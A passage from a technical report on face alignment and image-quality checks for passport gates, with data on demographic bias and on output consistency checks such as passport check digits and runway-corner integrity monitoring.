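| RCPR | 13.9% | 71.2% |

DCLM matched the hand-marked points best, yet it led to nearly twice as many false rejects as FacePoseNet. Chang and colleagues suggest that facial expressions are partly responsible. When a smile moves the corners of the mouth, an accurate detector records the movement, and the formula treats it as a change in head position. The researchers also point out that hand-marked points are themselves uncertain, especially along the jaw and in blurred images. OpenFace supplied the training labels for FacePoseNet but did much worse in the recognition test. One possible reason is that the researchers also shifted, rotated and rescaled the training faces, training FacePoseNet on positions that OpenFace may handle badly.

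The comparison wasn't perfectly controlled, because FacePoseNet received a face box enlarged by 25% and most of the other methods did not. The recognition system also rendered each face from new angles, which made it unusually dependent on a good pose estimate.

AbdAlmageed and colleagues had found much smaller differences a year earlier. They tried four landmark detectors in one recognition system, using the same face boxes for each. At a false accept rate of 1%, the system accepted 68.2% to 70.8% of genuine pairs, depending on the detector. They took this as a sign that recognition networks tolerate some displacement of the face.

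Part of the disagreement may come from how strict the threshold was. In the FacePoseNet tests, DCLM and FacePoseNet differed by 15.6 percentage points at 0.01% false accepts, but by only 4.5 points at 1%. The detectors in the earlier experiment also differed on difficult pairs. To accept 95% of genuine pairs, the system had to accept 23% to 25% of impostor pairs with three of the detectors, and 50% with CLNF. That fell to 27.5% when CLNF started from hand-marked points on the eyes and nose. Detectors that score about the same at a loose threshold can therefore perform quite differently at a strict one, such as at a passport gate.

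### What an error in eye position costs

Dutta (2015), in *Predicting Performance of a Face Recognition System Based on Image Quality*, measured the effect of wrong eye positions on recognition accuracy. Dutta moved the hand-marked eye positions in the test photographs by known amounts, then aligned the faces using the wrong positions. The training and stored reference photographs kept their correct alignment. All the faces were frontal and the lighting was constant, so any loss of accuracy came from the alignment.

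The five recognition systems used older methods than today's deep networks, so the error rates don't apply to a system such as ArcFace. The table gives the average of the false accept and false reject rates, at a threshold chosen using the correct eye positions. The eyes were 33 pixels apart in the aligned crop. In the last column, each eye position was shifted independently, by random amounts with a standard deviation of 3 pixels in each direction.

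| System | Correct eyes | Both eyes 3 pixels sideways | Each eye displaced at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eigenfaces | 12% | 30% | 26% |
| Fisherfaces | 8% | 39% | 37% |
| Gabor-Jet | 1% | 8% | 33% |
| LGBPHS | 1% | 4% | 32% |
| ISV | 0.02% | 0.2% | 4.5% |

Moving both eye landmarks together shifts the face without changing its size or tilt. Moving them separately changes the face's position, size and tilt, which was far more harmful for Gabor-Jet and LGBPHS. ISV was least affected because it models small blocks of the face independently, but it took 160 minutes for a run that Gabor-Jet finished in 3.

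Much of the increase in error came from keeping the threshold fixed. After the 3-pixel shift, Gabor-Jet's error rose eightfold with the old threshold, but with a newly chosen one it still separated genuine pairs from impostors almost perfectly. An engineer who sets the threshold on carefully hand-aligned photographs will therefore misjudge how the system performs with an automatic detector.

Some error in eye position is unavoidable, because people don't agree on where the centre of an eye is. Dutta compared the eye positions that two research institutes had marked by hand on the same 1,160 frontal photographs. The eyes were about 70 pixels apart, and 99% of the differences were within 4 pixels in each direction. A vertical difference of 4 pixels at one eye changes the tilt by about 3.3 degrees, nearly as much as the error in the worked example.

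A commercial detector, FaceVACS, was almost as consistent as the human annotators, but it placed the eye centres about 3 pixels away from theirs vertically. This small offset greatly reduced accuracy in most of the systems when the training and reference photographs used hand-marked eyes and the test photographs used FaceVACS. When FaceVACS located the eyes in all the photographs, accuracy was comparable to that with hand-marked eyes. Marking the same point consistently was therefore more important than which exact point was marked.

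A passport gate can meet this condition by running the same detector on the live image and the chip photograph. The condition is harder to meet with a database that keeps only embeddings, because if its operators replace the detector, they may have to recompute all the embeddings, which requires the original photographs.

Another commercial detector, Verilook, misplaced the eyes by more than 50 pixels in 15 of the 1,160 photographs. With eyes 70 pixels apart, a vertical error of that size at one eye would tilt the crop by about 36 degrees. According to Dutta, dark skin in photographs taken without a flash contributed to these failures. A gate that retries with another frame can recover from a landmark error caused by a blink or blur, but it is less likely to recover when the cause is the lighting and the traveller's skin colour, which stay the same in the next frame. The traveller may then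 be rejected on every visit.

### When inconsistent crops are worse than none

Kim, Yun and Ro (2022), in *Face Shape-Guided Deep Feature Alignment for Face Recognition Robust to Face Misalignment*, tested how newer networks respond to badly cropped faces. They used LFW pairs, where guessing would be right half the time, and three kinds of input. The first was aligned or cropped in the way each network was designed for. The second was a "random" crop, which extended each side of the face box by a random amount, up to one and a half times its width or height, so the face could end up small, off-centre and distorted. The third was the original photograph without any face detection.

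| Network | Intended alignment | Random crops | No face detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| SphereFace | 99.1% | 56.9% | 72.3% |
| CosFace | 99.5% | 64.6% | 80.1% |
| ArcFace | 99.7% | 64.1% | 79.0% |
| VGGFace2 | 99.1% | 85.7% | 77.9% |

SphereFace, CosFace and ArcFace performed worse with random crops than with no face detection. The researchers attributed this to a mismatch between the two photographs in a pair. Whole photographs contain a lot of background, but the program treats both photographs the same way. With random crops, one face may fill the image while the other is small and in a corner.

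VGGFace2 was the exception. Its developers had trained it on randomly placed crops, while the developers of the other three had mainly mirrored the training images. The way engineers train a network therefore affects how much it depends on alignment.

These random crops are much worse than most real mistakes, and they imitate a bad face box more than a misplaced eye. A milder test in the same study is closer to what might happen in practice. When the researchers skipped the landmarks and extended the face box by a quarter on every side, ArcFace's accuracy fell from 99.7% to 94.7%, which is nearly 19 times as many errors.

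### Making the network less dependent on alignment

A network can learn the transform, which removes the need for a hand-written fit. Zhong and colleagues placed a small network in front of the recognition network to predict the transform's parameters, and trained the two together. The training data identified only the person in each photograph, not landmarks or correct positions. The small network still learned to turn faces upright, much as engineers had been doing by hand. The system reached 99.08% on LFW, comparable to other single networks at the time, and the accuracy of the face box had surprisingly little effect on the result. A written formula still moved the pixels, but training determined the scale, rotation and shift. Engineers can't check these values against landmarks because the system has none.

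Kim, Yun and Ro instead trained a network to give similar embeddings for well-aligned and carelessly cropped versions of the same face. The network used landmarks during training but doesn't need them afterwards. Its accuracy on LFW was 99.3% at best and 97.5% with random crops. On well-aligned faces it made more errors than ArcFace, especially in a version of LFW with large age differences, where it scored 90.6% and ArcFace 93.6%. The two networks also differ in size and training data, so training for robustness to poor cropping may not explain the gap. VGGFace2, trained on the same data as the new network, scored lower than it on both sets of aligned faces.

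KP-RPE, the method that Kim and colleagues proposed in 2024, keeps the landmarks but gives them to the recognition network as an additional input. It works with vision transformers, networks that divide an image into patches and calculate how strongly each patch should draw on every other. For patches *i* and *j*, this strength depends on

(qᵢ · kⱼ + Bᵢⱼ) / √d

where *q* and *k* are lists of *d* numbers that the network computes from the patches, and *B* is an adjustment for position. In earlier designs of this kind, *B* depends only on where the two patches lie relative to each other, so it stays the same when the face is larger, tilted or off-centre. KP-RPE also takes into account where patch *i* lies relative to the five landmarks. The network can then learn a relation such as "just below the left eye" that holds wherever the eye is in the image.

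In this design, a landmark error distorts the adjustments but does not move the pixels of the face, so the network still has an undamaged image to work with. According to Kim and colleagues, KP-RPE improves recognition in low-quality images while maintaining or improving results on aligned ones. Alignment is still useful, since aligned images gave better results than unaligned ones in their comparison of position methods.

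### Do current systems still need it?

Most face recognition systems still use a landmark and alignment step. In *Wrong Input, Wrong Threshold*, Parlayıcı, Aptoula and Saygın (2026) describe deployed systems as finding five landmarks, fitting a similarity transform and cropping the image. They found that thresholds which kept false accepts near 1% on aligned crops allowed 2.3% to 5.4% on whole photographs. Poor alignment is therefore a security problem as well as an inconvenience to honest travellers. Anyone who changes or removes the step has to set the threshold again.

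*Toward Sub-1 kB Identity-Preserving Face Compression* (2026) tested several recognition networks on aligned 112-pixel crops and found that accuracy fell steadily as the crop became tighter, with the smallest network losing the most. Tighter crops enlarge the eyes, nose and mouth but cut off the hairline and jaw.

*Facial Age Estimation for Age Fraud Detection in National ID Systems* (2026) tested alignment on a related task, estimating a person's age from their face. One network had an average error of 3.77 years without alignment and 2.94 years with an ordinary geometric alignment. A more elaborate warp, which suppresses the background, increased the error to 3.88 years, but with another network it was slightly better than the ordinary alignment. An alignment method that works well with one network can therefore be worse than no alignment with another.

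The search for alternatives is most active where landmarks are hard to find. *Person Recognition at Altitude and Range* (2025) describes a system that recognises people from far away or from above. The system uses KP-RPE because conventional networks rely on properly aligned faces. *SapiensID* (2025) drops alignment altogether, so that one network can handle any image of a person, with or without a visible face. A passport gate avoids these conditions by controlling the lighting and asking the traveller to face the camera.

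The case for alignment remains strong for cooperative travellers. In the LFW results for ArcFace, the error rate was 0.28% with alignment and 5.28% with the loosely extended face box. If a failed alignment does roughly as much harm as a random crop, which gave an error rate of 35.9%, alignment would have to fail on about 14% of pairs before the loose box did better. Under the same assumption, if alignment failed on only 1% of pairs, the overall error rate would be about 0.64%, and more than half of the errors would come from that 1%. Alignment would still remove most of the loose box's errors, but the remaining errors would fall largely on the people whose landmarks the detector finds hardest to locate.

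## Setting rules that accept or refuse an image

A gate can prompt for another photograph before recognition if the eyes are shut, the face is too small or the light is poor. Several of its rules use the same landmarks as alignment, so a misplaced landmark can also make the gate refuse a good photograph.

A well-documented example is OFIQ (Open Source Face Image Quality), free software that computes the measures in ISO/IEC 29794-5, an international standard published in April 2025. Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) leads the project, and the company secunet wrote the code. The work began with the Entry/Exit System, the EU's database of travellers from outside the Union. *Facial Metrics for EES (EESFM)* (Merkle, Rathgeb and colleagues, 2022) explains that EU law requires face images in that system to meet a photographic standard. OFIQ only gives scores. To use them to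 accept or refuse images, an operator must decide which scores are too low.

### Learned stages and written measures

OFIQ first runs several neural networks. *Face Image Quality Measures in OFIQ* (Tams, 2023) lists them as they stood shortly before the software's first release. One finds the face and another locates its landmarks. For each of these tasks, the team chose the most robust candidate, although another landmark detector was faster. Other networks label each pixel as skin, hair, clothing or background, mark anything that covers the face, and estimate which way the head is turned. Hand-written computations then turn these outputs into quality measures.

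| Output of the learned stage | Written measures that use it |
|---|---|
| Landmarks | Eyes open, mouth closed, distance between the eyes, head size, position in the frame |
| Map of covered areas, with landmarks | Share of the face, eyes or mouth that something covers |
| Pixel labels | Evenness of the background, share of pixels showing a hat or scarf |
| Head pose | Angles of the head, correction of the eye distance |
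| Face region within the landmarks | Brightness, contrast and exposure |

Some measures are learned. eu-LISA's *OFIQ*, a list of answers from the agency that runs the EU's border databases, describes the sharpness measure as a classifier trained on the outputs of several hand-written edge filters. Measuring facial expression also requires a trained model.

The final draft of the standard, ISO/IEC's *Information technology* (2024), has no approved measure for several of its requirements, including the absence of motion blur and eyes that look at the camera. The OFIQ team tried to measure motion blur. *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) Part 11* (Yang, Grother and colleagues, 2024) reports tests by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in which the team's blur values had a rank correlation of only 0.33 with the true amount of blur. Nine of the ten other algorithms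 scored above 0.8.

### Measuring the eyes and mouth

For each eye, the software finds the largest gap between the upper and lower lids. It takes the smaller of the two gaps, so that one closed eye is enough to fail, and divides it by a length on the face:

eye opening = min(left gap, right gap) / T

Here *T* is the distance from the chin to the midpoint between the eyes. Dividing by *T* makes the result independent of how close the person stands to the camera. NIST's first version of this test divided instead by the distance between the eyes, which shrinks when the head turns sideways.

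The mouth measure has the same form:

mouth opening = largest gap between the inner edges of the lips / T

A closed mouth gives a value of zero however full the lips are, but the value for open eyes varies from person to person because eyelid openings differ.

The distance between the eyes needs a correction for turned heads:

eye distance = distance in the image / cos(yaw)

Yaw is the angle by which the head turns left or right. If the eyes are 78 pixels apart in the image and the yaw is 30 degrees, the corrected distance is 78 / cos 30°, or 90 pixels, which just meets the minimum that Frontex recommends for passport gates.

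All three formulas are exact, but their inputs contain errors. Yang and colleagues measured the eye openings in 107 police photographs by hand and compared them with the software's values. The openings ran from zero to roughly 0.1, and an OFIQ version from November 2023 was off by 0.01 on average. That error is less than 2 pixels if the chin is 170 pixels below the eyes, but it is about a tenth of the range between shut and wide open.

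Errors in estimated yaw also affect the calculated eye distance. In the same tests, two OFIQ versions were off by about 4 degrees on one set of photographs and by 11 to 14 degrees on two others, partly because NIST counted each undetected face as an error of 45 degrees. If a head is turned by 20 degrees and the network estimates 32, the formula makes the eye distance 11% too large, and a face with a true distance of 82 pixels passes a 90-pixel minimum.

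A network can also judge directly whether the eyes are open. Tams compared three ways to measure eye openness. A simple ratio of the eye's height to its width was the least accurate, and a network retrained on 28,000 images instead of 1,500 was the most accurate. The standard nevertheless uses a formula, whose errors an engineer can trace to particular eyelid landmarks.

### From a measurement to a score

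OFIQ converts measurements into whole numbers from 0 to 100, with higher scores for better images. For measures such as eye opening, it uses an S-shaped curve:

score = 100 / (1 + e^((x₀ − x) / w))

A measurement *x* equal to *x*₀ scores 50, and *w* sets how steeply the score rises around that point. The curve is reversed for the mouth, so a wide opening scores low. With the invented values *x*₀ = 0.04 and *w* = 0.01, an eye opening of 0.08 scores 98, 0.06 scores 88, 0.045 scores 62 and 0.03 scores 27.

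The conversion keeps the photographs in the same order, so refusing eye scores below 62 has the same effect as refusing eye openings below 0.045, apart from rounding. A score of 62 for the eyes also doesn't necessarily mean the same risk of a recognition error as a score of 62 for brightness.

The same photograph can score slightly differently on two machines because their processors do the arithmetic differently. According to eu-LISA, the standard's conformance test allows a difference of one point. A photograph right at the threshold may therefore pass on one machine and fail on another.

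### The error-versus-discard curve

A gate is useful for recognition if the images it refuses would have caused errors. To test this, evaluators compare pairs of photographs of the same person, sort the pairs by quality score, remove the lowest-scoring fraction and calculate the false reject rate for the rest. They repeat this with increasing fractions and plot the error-versus-discard curve, which falls steeply for a good quality score and stays flat for a random one.

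Yang and colleagues used good visa-style photographs and poorer webcam pictures from airport arrivals, and scored only the webcam pictures. They averaged the false reject rates of 15 recognition algorithms from different developers. They set the recognition thresholds to give false reject rates of 0.5%, 1%, 2% and 5% before removing any images, to see how the starting rate affects the result. Their plots include a reference line at half the starting rate.

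A quality score has to be very good to reach that line. The table shows what it would take to halve the rate with a gate that refused the 500 worst-scored images out of 10,000. The figures come from arithmetic, not from NIST's results.

| False reject rate before | Errors before | Errors that the gate must catch | Usable images that it also refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 500 | 262 | 238 |
| 2% | 200 | 105 | 395 |
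| 1% | 100 | 52 | 448 |
| 0.5% | 50 | 26 | 474 |

At a starting error rate of 0.5%, refusing images at random would catch two or three of the 50 errors. Refusing them by score catches 26, about ten times as many, but 95% of the refused images would have matched. As recognition networks improve, a rule that refuses a fixed share of images will refuse more usable photographs for each error it prevents.

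secunet's quality algorithm did best among 53 in NIST's tests, according to the company's Johannes Merkle, whose talk Biometric Update's *OFIQ community reviews early results of biometric quality assessment tool* describes. At the same meeting, eu-LISA presented a comparison on its own matching system, in which OFIQ predicted accuracy significantly better than the quality score of the company that had supplied the system. The second result is the more relevant one for a buyer, because a supplier would be expected to know its own recognition network best. The article gives no error rates for either result, so neither shows how many false rejects a border agency would avoid.

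### One learned score or many written measures

OFIQ's overall score comes from MagFace, a recognition network trained to produce longer embedding vectors for faces it can recognise easily. The software converts the vector's length to a score from 0 to 100. The OFIQ team also considered combining the individual measures into an overall score.

The learned score probably predicts recognition errors better than the individual measures do, because its training ties it directly to recognition. The individual measures vary widely in how much they relate to recognition. Tams noted that covering the mouth had a great effect, while unnatural colour had a marginal effect and lens distortion had little. Some of the written measures exist for other reasons. A passport photograph also has to be usable by a human examiner, and photographic rules forbid an open mouth whether or not it affects a network's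 accuracy. The evidence for the learned score's advantage is indirect, because Yang and colleagues drew error-versus-discard curves only for overall scores and judged the individual measures by how accurately they detected a defect.

The gate still needs the individual measures to give advice. If they are all high but the overall score is low, it can only ask for another photograph.

### Choosing a threshold

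The standard sets no thresholds. eu-LISA explains that the right value depends on the system and its purpose, and that a separate technical report, ISO/IEC 25722, will recommend values for each use. An operator can work out a starting value by comparing costs. Let *p* be the chance that the present image causes a false reject, and *p′* the chance for a new photograph. Asking for the new photograph is worthwhile if

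(p − p′) × cost of a false reject > cost of another photograph

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a false reject delays a traveller by 60 seconds at the officer's desk and another photograph takes 3 seconds. The gate should then refuse an image only if a new one would lower the chance of a false reject by more than 5 percentage points. A passport photograph justifies a stricter threshold, because the passport may be in use for ten years and a poor image can cause trouble at every border crossing.

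The operator can estimate *p* by running the recognition network on images from its own cameras, without refusing any, and counting the false rejects at each quality score. Estimating *p′* requires second photographs of the same people. *p′* is much lower than *p* for a traveller who blinked, but the two are about equal for a traveller whose eyes always score low, so refusing that traveller's image only causes delay.

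The operator also needs refusal rates for different groups of people at the chosen threshold. Measuring these rates takes many images. If the gate refuses 1% of a group, a test of 1,000 people from that group should produce about 10 refusals, but anywhere from 4 to 16 would be unsurprising.

### One threshold, two groups

The following example, with invented numbers, shows how the same threshold can affect two groups very differently. People looking normally at the camera have an average eye opening of 0.080 in group A and 0.060 in group B. Within each group, the openings follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.012. A person caught in mid-blink has an opening of 0.025, and the gate should refuse that image. The landmark network adds a random error with a standard deviation of 0.010, close to the average error that NIST measured.

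| Threshold | Landmarks | Group A wrongly refused | Group B wrongly refused | Mid-blink photographs accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.045 | With error | 1.3% | 17% | 2.3% |
| 0.045 | Exact | 0.2% | 11% | 0% |
| 0.030 | With error | 0.07% | 2.7% | 31% |
| 0.030 | Exact | under 0.01% | 0.6% | 0% |

If group B makes up a tenth of the people, the first gate wrongly refuses 2.9% of people overall but 17% of group B. With perfect landmarks and the same threshold, it would still wrongly refuse 11% of group B, because the threshold is too high for many of them. Lowering only the threshold helps group B but accepts nearly a third of the mid-blink photographs. With better landmarks, the engineer can lower the threshold without accepting those photographs.

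### Passport photographs and drowsy drivers

In December 2016, Reuters reported that New Zealand's online passport system had rejected a photograph of Richard Lee, a 22-year-old man of Asian descent, with a message that his eyes were closed, although they were open. A government spokesman said that the system rejected up to 20% of photographs for various reasons, that closed eyes were the most common error, and that the message Lee received was generic. According to other press reports, passport staff told Lee that shadow around his eyes and uneven lighting had caused the problem.

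That explanation suggests a measurement error, since shadow can hide the edge of an eyelid. But the software could also have measured the eye opening correctly and rejected the photograph because the threshold was set for wider eyes. To find out which happened, an engineer could measure the opening by hand, as NIST does, and compare the result with the software's value and the threshold. The engineer could also test a better-lit photograph of the same person. If it passed, the threshold alone could not explain the rejection.

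BBC News tested the British government's online passport photo checker in October 2020 with more than 1,000 photographs of politicians. The checker rated the photographs of 22% of darker-skinned women as poor quality, compared with 14% for lighter-skinned women, 15% for darker-skinned men and 9% for lighter-skinned men. One student, Elaine Owusu, received a message that her mouth appeared to be open, although it was closed. She had the photograph approved after writing an explanatory note.

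If the checker measured the gap between the lips, her case was probably caused by misplaced facial landmarks. A correctly measured closed mouth has a gap of zero for everyone, so a rule that refused hers would refuse all closed mouths. The overall difference by skin colour may have another cause. A rule that treats a dark face as a sign of poor exposure can be wrong even when brightness is measured perfectly, because brightness depends on the skin as well as the lighting. Better landmarks would not help, and a lower threshold would accept more photographs that really are too dark. The engineer would need to measure something else, such as the light falling on the face.

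Documents released in 2019 showed that the Home Office knew about the problem before launch. In its user research, people with very light or very dark skin had difficulty providing an acceptable photograph, but officials judged the overall performance good enough.

In July 2022, Chinese media reported a motoring blogger's complaint that the driver monitor in his XPeng car had treated his narrow eyes as a sign of sleep and deducted points from his driver-assistance score. XPeng's algorithm isn't public, so outsiders can't tell whether it measured his eyes wrongly or applied an unsuitable limit to a correct measurement. A fixed limit would be an avoidable mistake in a car, because the monitor observes the same driver for minutes or hours and can learn how wide that person's eyes normally are, then check for a drop below that level. A passport checker has only one photograph, so it has no such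 baseline unless it uses the applicant's previous passport picture.

### Evidence on bias in OFIQ

All three systems were separate from OFIQ. At the meeting that Biometric Update covered, Merkle said that OFIQ's measures for open eyes and a closed mouth showed no demographic bias. He works for the company that developed the measures, and the article cites no data.

The closest published evidence is from Kabbani, Raja and colleagues (2025), in *Demographic Variability in Face Image Quality Measures*. They ran all of OFIQ's measures on four sets of photographs and compared the scores by age, gender and skin tone. Only two measures, average brightness and the range between dark and light, differed clearly, and darker skin scored lower on both. This gives Merkle's statement limited support. But skin tone indicates little about eyelid shape, and the study didn't compare people by ancestry or eye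 opening, so it doesn't show whether OFIQ would have accepted Lee's photograph.

*OFIQ Evaluation* (Gentric, 2024) found that some other measures were biased by gender or skin tone. Gentric works for IDEMIA, which has its own quality algorithm in the NIST tests and so has a commercial interest in the result. The evaluation used 8 million images of 4 million people from a working system, with gender taken from their passports. A threshold on the overall score that refused 1% of men refused 2.7% of women, and a lower threshold that refused 0.1% of men refused 0.31% of women. On smaller sets of images, the lighting measures refused more than 20% of darker-skinned people at a threshold that refused 1% of lighter-skinned people. Gentric did not name the eye and mouth measures among the biased ones.

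Kabbani and colleagues saw no clear gender difference in the overall score, but the two findings are compatible. They compared whole distributions of scores, whereas a gate acts only on the lowest ones. If men's and women's scores both follow bell curves of equal width, lowering one curve by 0.4 standard deviations raises its refusal rate from 1% to 2.7%. The curves would still overlap so much that they would look nearly alike on a plot, and a randomly chosen man would score higher than a randomly chosen woman only 61% of the time.

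The photographs in Gentric's smaller sets had all worked in face recognition, so most refusals there would have blocked usable photographs without preventing an error. The two studies agree on the lighting measures. eu-LISA says the variation in the exposure measures is known and that developers are investigating new algorithms for OFIQ 2, which secunet hopes to release before the end of 2027.

### What a gate buys and what it costs

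The main benefit of a gate is that a poor photograph can be retaken while the person is still in front of the camera. ISO/IEC notes that a server often checks the picture only later, and replacing it then takes another appointment hours or days afterwards. An immediate check with specific advice, such as "open your eyes" or "move closer", lets the person correct a blink or a bad distance in seconds. The check can also keep a poor image out of a passport, where the image might cause false rejects for years.

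Each added rule also refuses some good photographs. If 20 independent rules each refuse 1% of them, together they refuse about 18%. The total will usually be lower in practice because rules overlap, and a dark picture may fail several at once. An operator can limit these refusals by enforcing only the rules that the law requires or that predict recognition errors, and by using the rest for advice.

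Taking another photograph rarely helps when the cause of a refusal is eyelid shape or skin colour, just as it rarely helps when alignment misplaces the eyes. A person whose eyes are already open cannot follow an instruction to open them. After two or three failures with the same message, the gate should send the photograph to a person who can overrule the refusal. The operator should also record these decisions, because when staff overrule a rule mostly for one group, the cause is a landmark error, a bad threshold or the wrong measure.

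## Checking the network's output for consistency

An output check can catch errors on images that look good and pass every input check. The simplest output checks look for contradictions within the network's answer, such as a traffic light labeled both red and green. They don't require a second sensor or knowledge of the right answer.

### The check digit in a passport

The photo page of a passport ends with two lines of letters and digits for machines to read. A border gate photographs these lines, and a character recogniser, often a neural network, converts the image to text. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency, sets the format for machine-readable travel documents, or MRTDs. ICAO's *Specifications Common to all MRTDs* adds a check digit to certain fields, such as the document number, so that the gate's software can check for reading errors.

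The software first gives each character a value. Digits keep their own value, the letters A to Z count as 10 to 35, and the symbol that fills empty positions counts as 0. It multiplies these values by the repeating weights 7, 3 and 1, adds the products, and divides the total by 10. The remainder is the check digit. For the document number L898902C3, the calculation is:

| Character | L | 8 | 9 | 8 | 9 | 0 | 2 | C | 3 |
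|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value | 21 | 8 | 9 | 8 | 9 | 0 | 2 | 12 | 3 |
| Weight | 7 | 3 | 1 | 7 | 3 | 1 | 7 | 3 | 1 |
| Product | 147 | 24 | 9 | 56 | 27 | 0 | 14 | 36 | 3 |

The products add up to 316, so the check digit is 6. Suppose the recogniser reads the first 8 as a B. The value at that position rises from 8 to 11, and the total rises to 325. The remainder is then 5. This doesn't match the printed 6, so the software rejects the reading and can try again.

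Misreading one character changes the total by that character's weight times the difference between the correct and misread values. Because the weights 7, 3 and 1 have no factor in common with 10, the remainder stays the same only if the values differ by a multiple of 10. Two different digits never differ by that much, so the check catches every case in which the recogniser mistakes one digit for another. It can miss errors that involve letters. G counts as 16, so reading a 6 as a G changes the total by 10, 30 or 70, and the check misses the error in any position. It also misses confusions between S and 8, which differ by 20, and between P and F, which differ by 10.

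The check cannot distinguish the two characters in 48 of the 630 possible pairs of different letters and digits. It would catch about 92% of single errors if recognisers confused characters at random, but they tend to confuse characters that look alike. The check catches O read as 0 and I read as 1, but it misses 6 read as G, so it would miss most errors from a recogniser that mainly made that mistake. ICAO makes look-alike errors rarer by requiring OCR-B, a typeface designed for machine reading.

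A second rule can catch some of the misreadings that the check digit misses. Dates contain only digits, apart from fillers for unknown parts, so software can reject a G in a date of birth. This doesn't help with document numbers, which may mix letters and digits. Passports also have a check digit that covers several fields together, but it uses the same arithmetic and so misses the same confusions. The chip provides a better test, because gates normally derive the key that unlocks it from the document number, date of birth and expiry date. If the software has misread the number, the chip stays locked.

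### Runway corners that must fit one pose

The same idea works with geometry if the network measures more than the system needs. Valentin, Katz and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System*, applied it to a network that finds the four corners of a runway in images from a landing aircraft. They borrowed the method, called receiver autonomous integrity monitoring (RAIM), from satellite navigation. A satellite receiver needs four signals to work out its position and correct its clock. With a fifth, it can test whether all the signals are consistent with one position.

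For each corner, the network outputs a horizontal and a vertical position, each with an uncertainty in pixels. Training penalises the network for being confidently wrong, but also for reporting needlessly large uncertainties. The check then has four steps:

1. Find the aircraft's pose that best fits the four corners, giving less weight to the uncertain ones.
2. Use the projection formula to calculate where the corners should appear from that pose.
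3. Divide each difference between the network's coordinate and the calculated one by the predicted uncertainty, then square the results and add them up.
4. Refuse the answer if the total is above a threshold.

In symbols, the total is

S = Σ (dᵢ / σᵢ)²

where *d* is the difference in pixels that remains after the fit, σ is the predicted uncertainty, and the sum runs over all eight coordinates. (The full algorithm also removes any part of the difference that a small further change of pose could explain.)

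A pose has six unknowns, so eight coordinates leave two spare measurements, or two degrees of freedom. If the network's errors follow the bell curves it predicts, *S* follows a known distribution, the chi-squared distribution with two degrees of freedom. An engineer can then choose the share α of good answers that the check may wrongly refuse and calculate the threshold:

threshold = −2 ln α

A threshold of 9.2 rejects 1% of good answers. Because the system processes at least 30 images a second, that would mean a false alarm about every three seconds. A threshold of 27.6 reduces this to one false alarm in a million images, or about one every nine hours.

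A stricter limit on false alarms lets larger errors through. The fit can use its six unknowns to absorb much of an error, and on average only two eighths of the squared error remains. If every uncertainty is 1 pixel and one coordinate has an additional error of *e* pixels, the average value of *S* over the eight coordinates is

S = 2 + e² / 4

This reaches 9.2 when the error is 5.4 pixels and 27.6 when it is about 10 pixels. More landmarks would help. Eight known points instead of four would give ten spare measurements, and on average ten sixteenths of a squared error would remain. With three points there would be no spare measurements, so the check could not work. It fails for the same reason when a face alignment formula uses only the two eyes.

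Valentin and colleagues tested the check on 1,261 images of runways. On the network's normal predictions, *S* closely followed the theoretical distribution. They also simulated a fault based on a real mistake, in which the network had placed the far end of the runway 184 metres too close. The simulated faults produced values of *S* clearly separate from the normal ones. However, the paper gives no detection rate, and a single large fault doesn't show how well the check would catch an error of 20 metres.

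The check also depends on the network's own estimate of its uncertainty. The tested network was slightly overconfident, and the researchers suggest increasing its uncertainties by about 20%. Without the correction, errors 20% larger than predicted would make *S* 44% larger, and a threshold meant to refuse 1% of good answers would refuse about 4%. Overestimating uncertainty is more dangerous. A corner that is 10 pixels off adds very little to *S* if the network reports an uncertainty of 10 pixels, so the system needs a separate limit on uncertainty. The last step of the paper's pseudocode also contradicts its text and would refuse the answers that fit best, so implementations should follow the text.

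Some errors leave the corners consistent with each other, so the check misses them. Suppose an airport has two parallel runways of the same size, and the network marks the corners of the wrong one. All four corners fit a possible pose, so *S* is small, but the calculated position is off by the distance between the runways. Valentin and colleagues acknowledge that their check gets worse as the errors at different corners become more alike, and that it cannot detect the fault if the errors are perfectly correlated. A single network that processes all four corners in one image could easily make correlated errors, for example when glare or an unfamiliar runway marking affects all of them.

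### Rules across video frames

Most objects in a video can't vanish and reappear from one frame to the next. Kang, Raghavan and colleagues (2020), in *Model Assertions for Monitoring and Improving ML Models*, turned observations of this kind into short programs that they call model assertions. Each program takes the inputs and outputs of a network and returns a score that is above zero if something looks wrong. The researchers tested several, including these:

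- Flicker: a vehicle disappears and then comes back within a set time.
- Appear: a vehicle shows up only briefly.
- Multibox: three detected vehicles overlap heavily, which usually means that the network has counted one vehicle several times.
- ECG: the diagnosis of a heart rhythm changes and then changes back within 30 seconds, although European guidelines require at least 30 seconds of signal to diagnose the condition in question.

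None of the assertions needed more than 60 lines of code. For each one, the researchers picked 50 flagged outputs at random and checked by hand whether the network was wrong. It was wrong in 96% of the flicker cases, 88% of the appear cases, and all of the multibox and ECG cases. Some of the errors had higher confidence scores than 94% of the network's detections, so a rule that rejected only low-confidence outputs would have missed them.

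These percentages measure precision, the share of flagged answers that were wrong. They don't measure coverage, the share of wrong answers that the rule flagged. Suppose a network makes errors in 200 of 1,000 frames, and a flicker rule flags 25 frames, 24 of them correctly. Its precision is 96%, but it catches only 12% of the errors. Discarding the flagged frames lowers the error rate among the rest from 20% to 18%. High precision is also easier to achieve with a poor network. The vehicle detector in the video test scored only 34.4 out of 100 on the usual accuracy measure, so many outputs would have been wrong even if they had been flagged at random.

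A flicker rule can catch a missed pedestrian only if the network detects that pedestrian in other frames. *TRIM*, a 2026 proposal for monitoring object detectors in cars, points out a similar weakness in rules that use the detector's confidence, since a missed object may leave no candidate detection and so no confidence value to test. The flicker rule also fails to catch a steady misclassification, such as a cyclist labelled as a pedestrian in every frame.

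Rules that compare frames also take time. The flicker rule cannot fire until the object has come back. If the object is gone for half a second, a car on a motorway travels about 15 metres before the rule can fire. Waiting for a second warning before raising an alarm reduces false alarms but adds delay and misses more errors. *Drive the Thoughts* (2026) measured this tradeoff for driving networks that write out their reasoning before they choose a path. A language model checked whether the path matched the reasoning, and a hand-written rule decided how many warnings in a row should raise an alarm. People had judged 25 of the 92 test cases to be inconsistent.

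| Warnings needed in a row | Inconsistencies caught, of 25 | Share of alarms that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22 | 58% |
| 2 | 15 | 88% |

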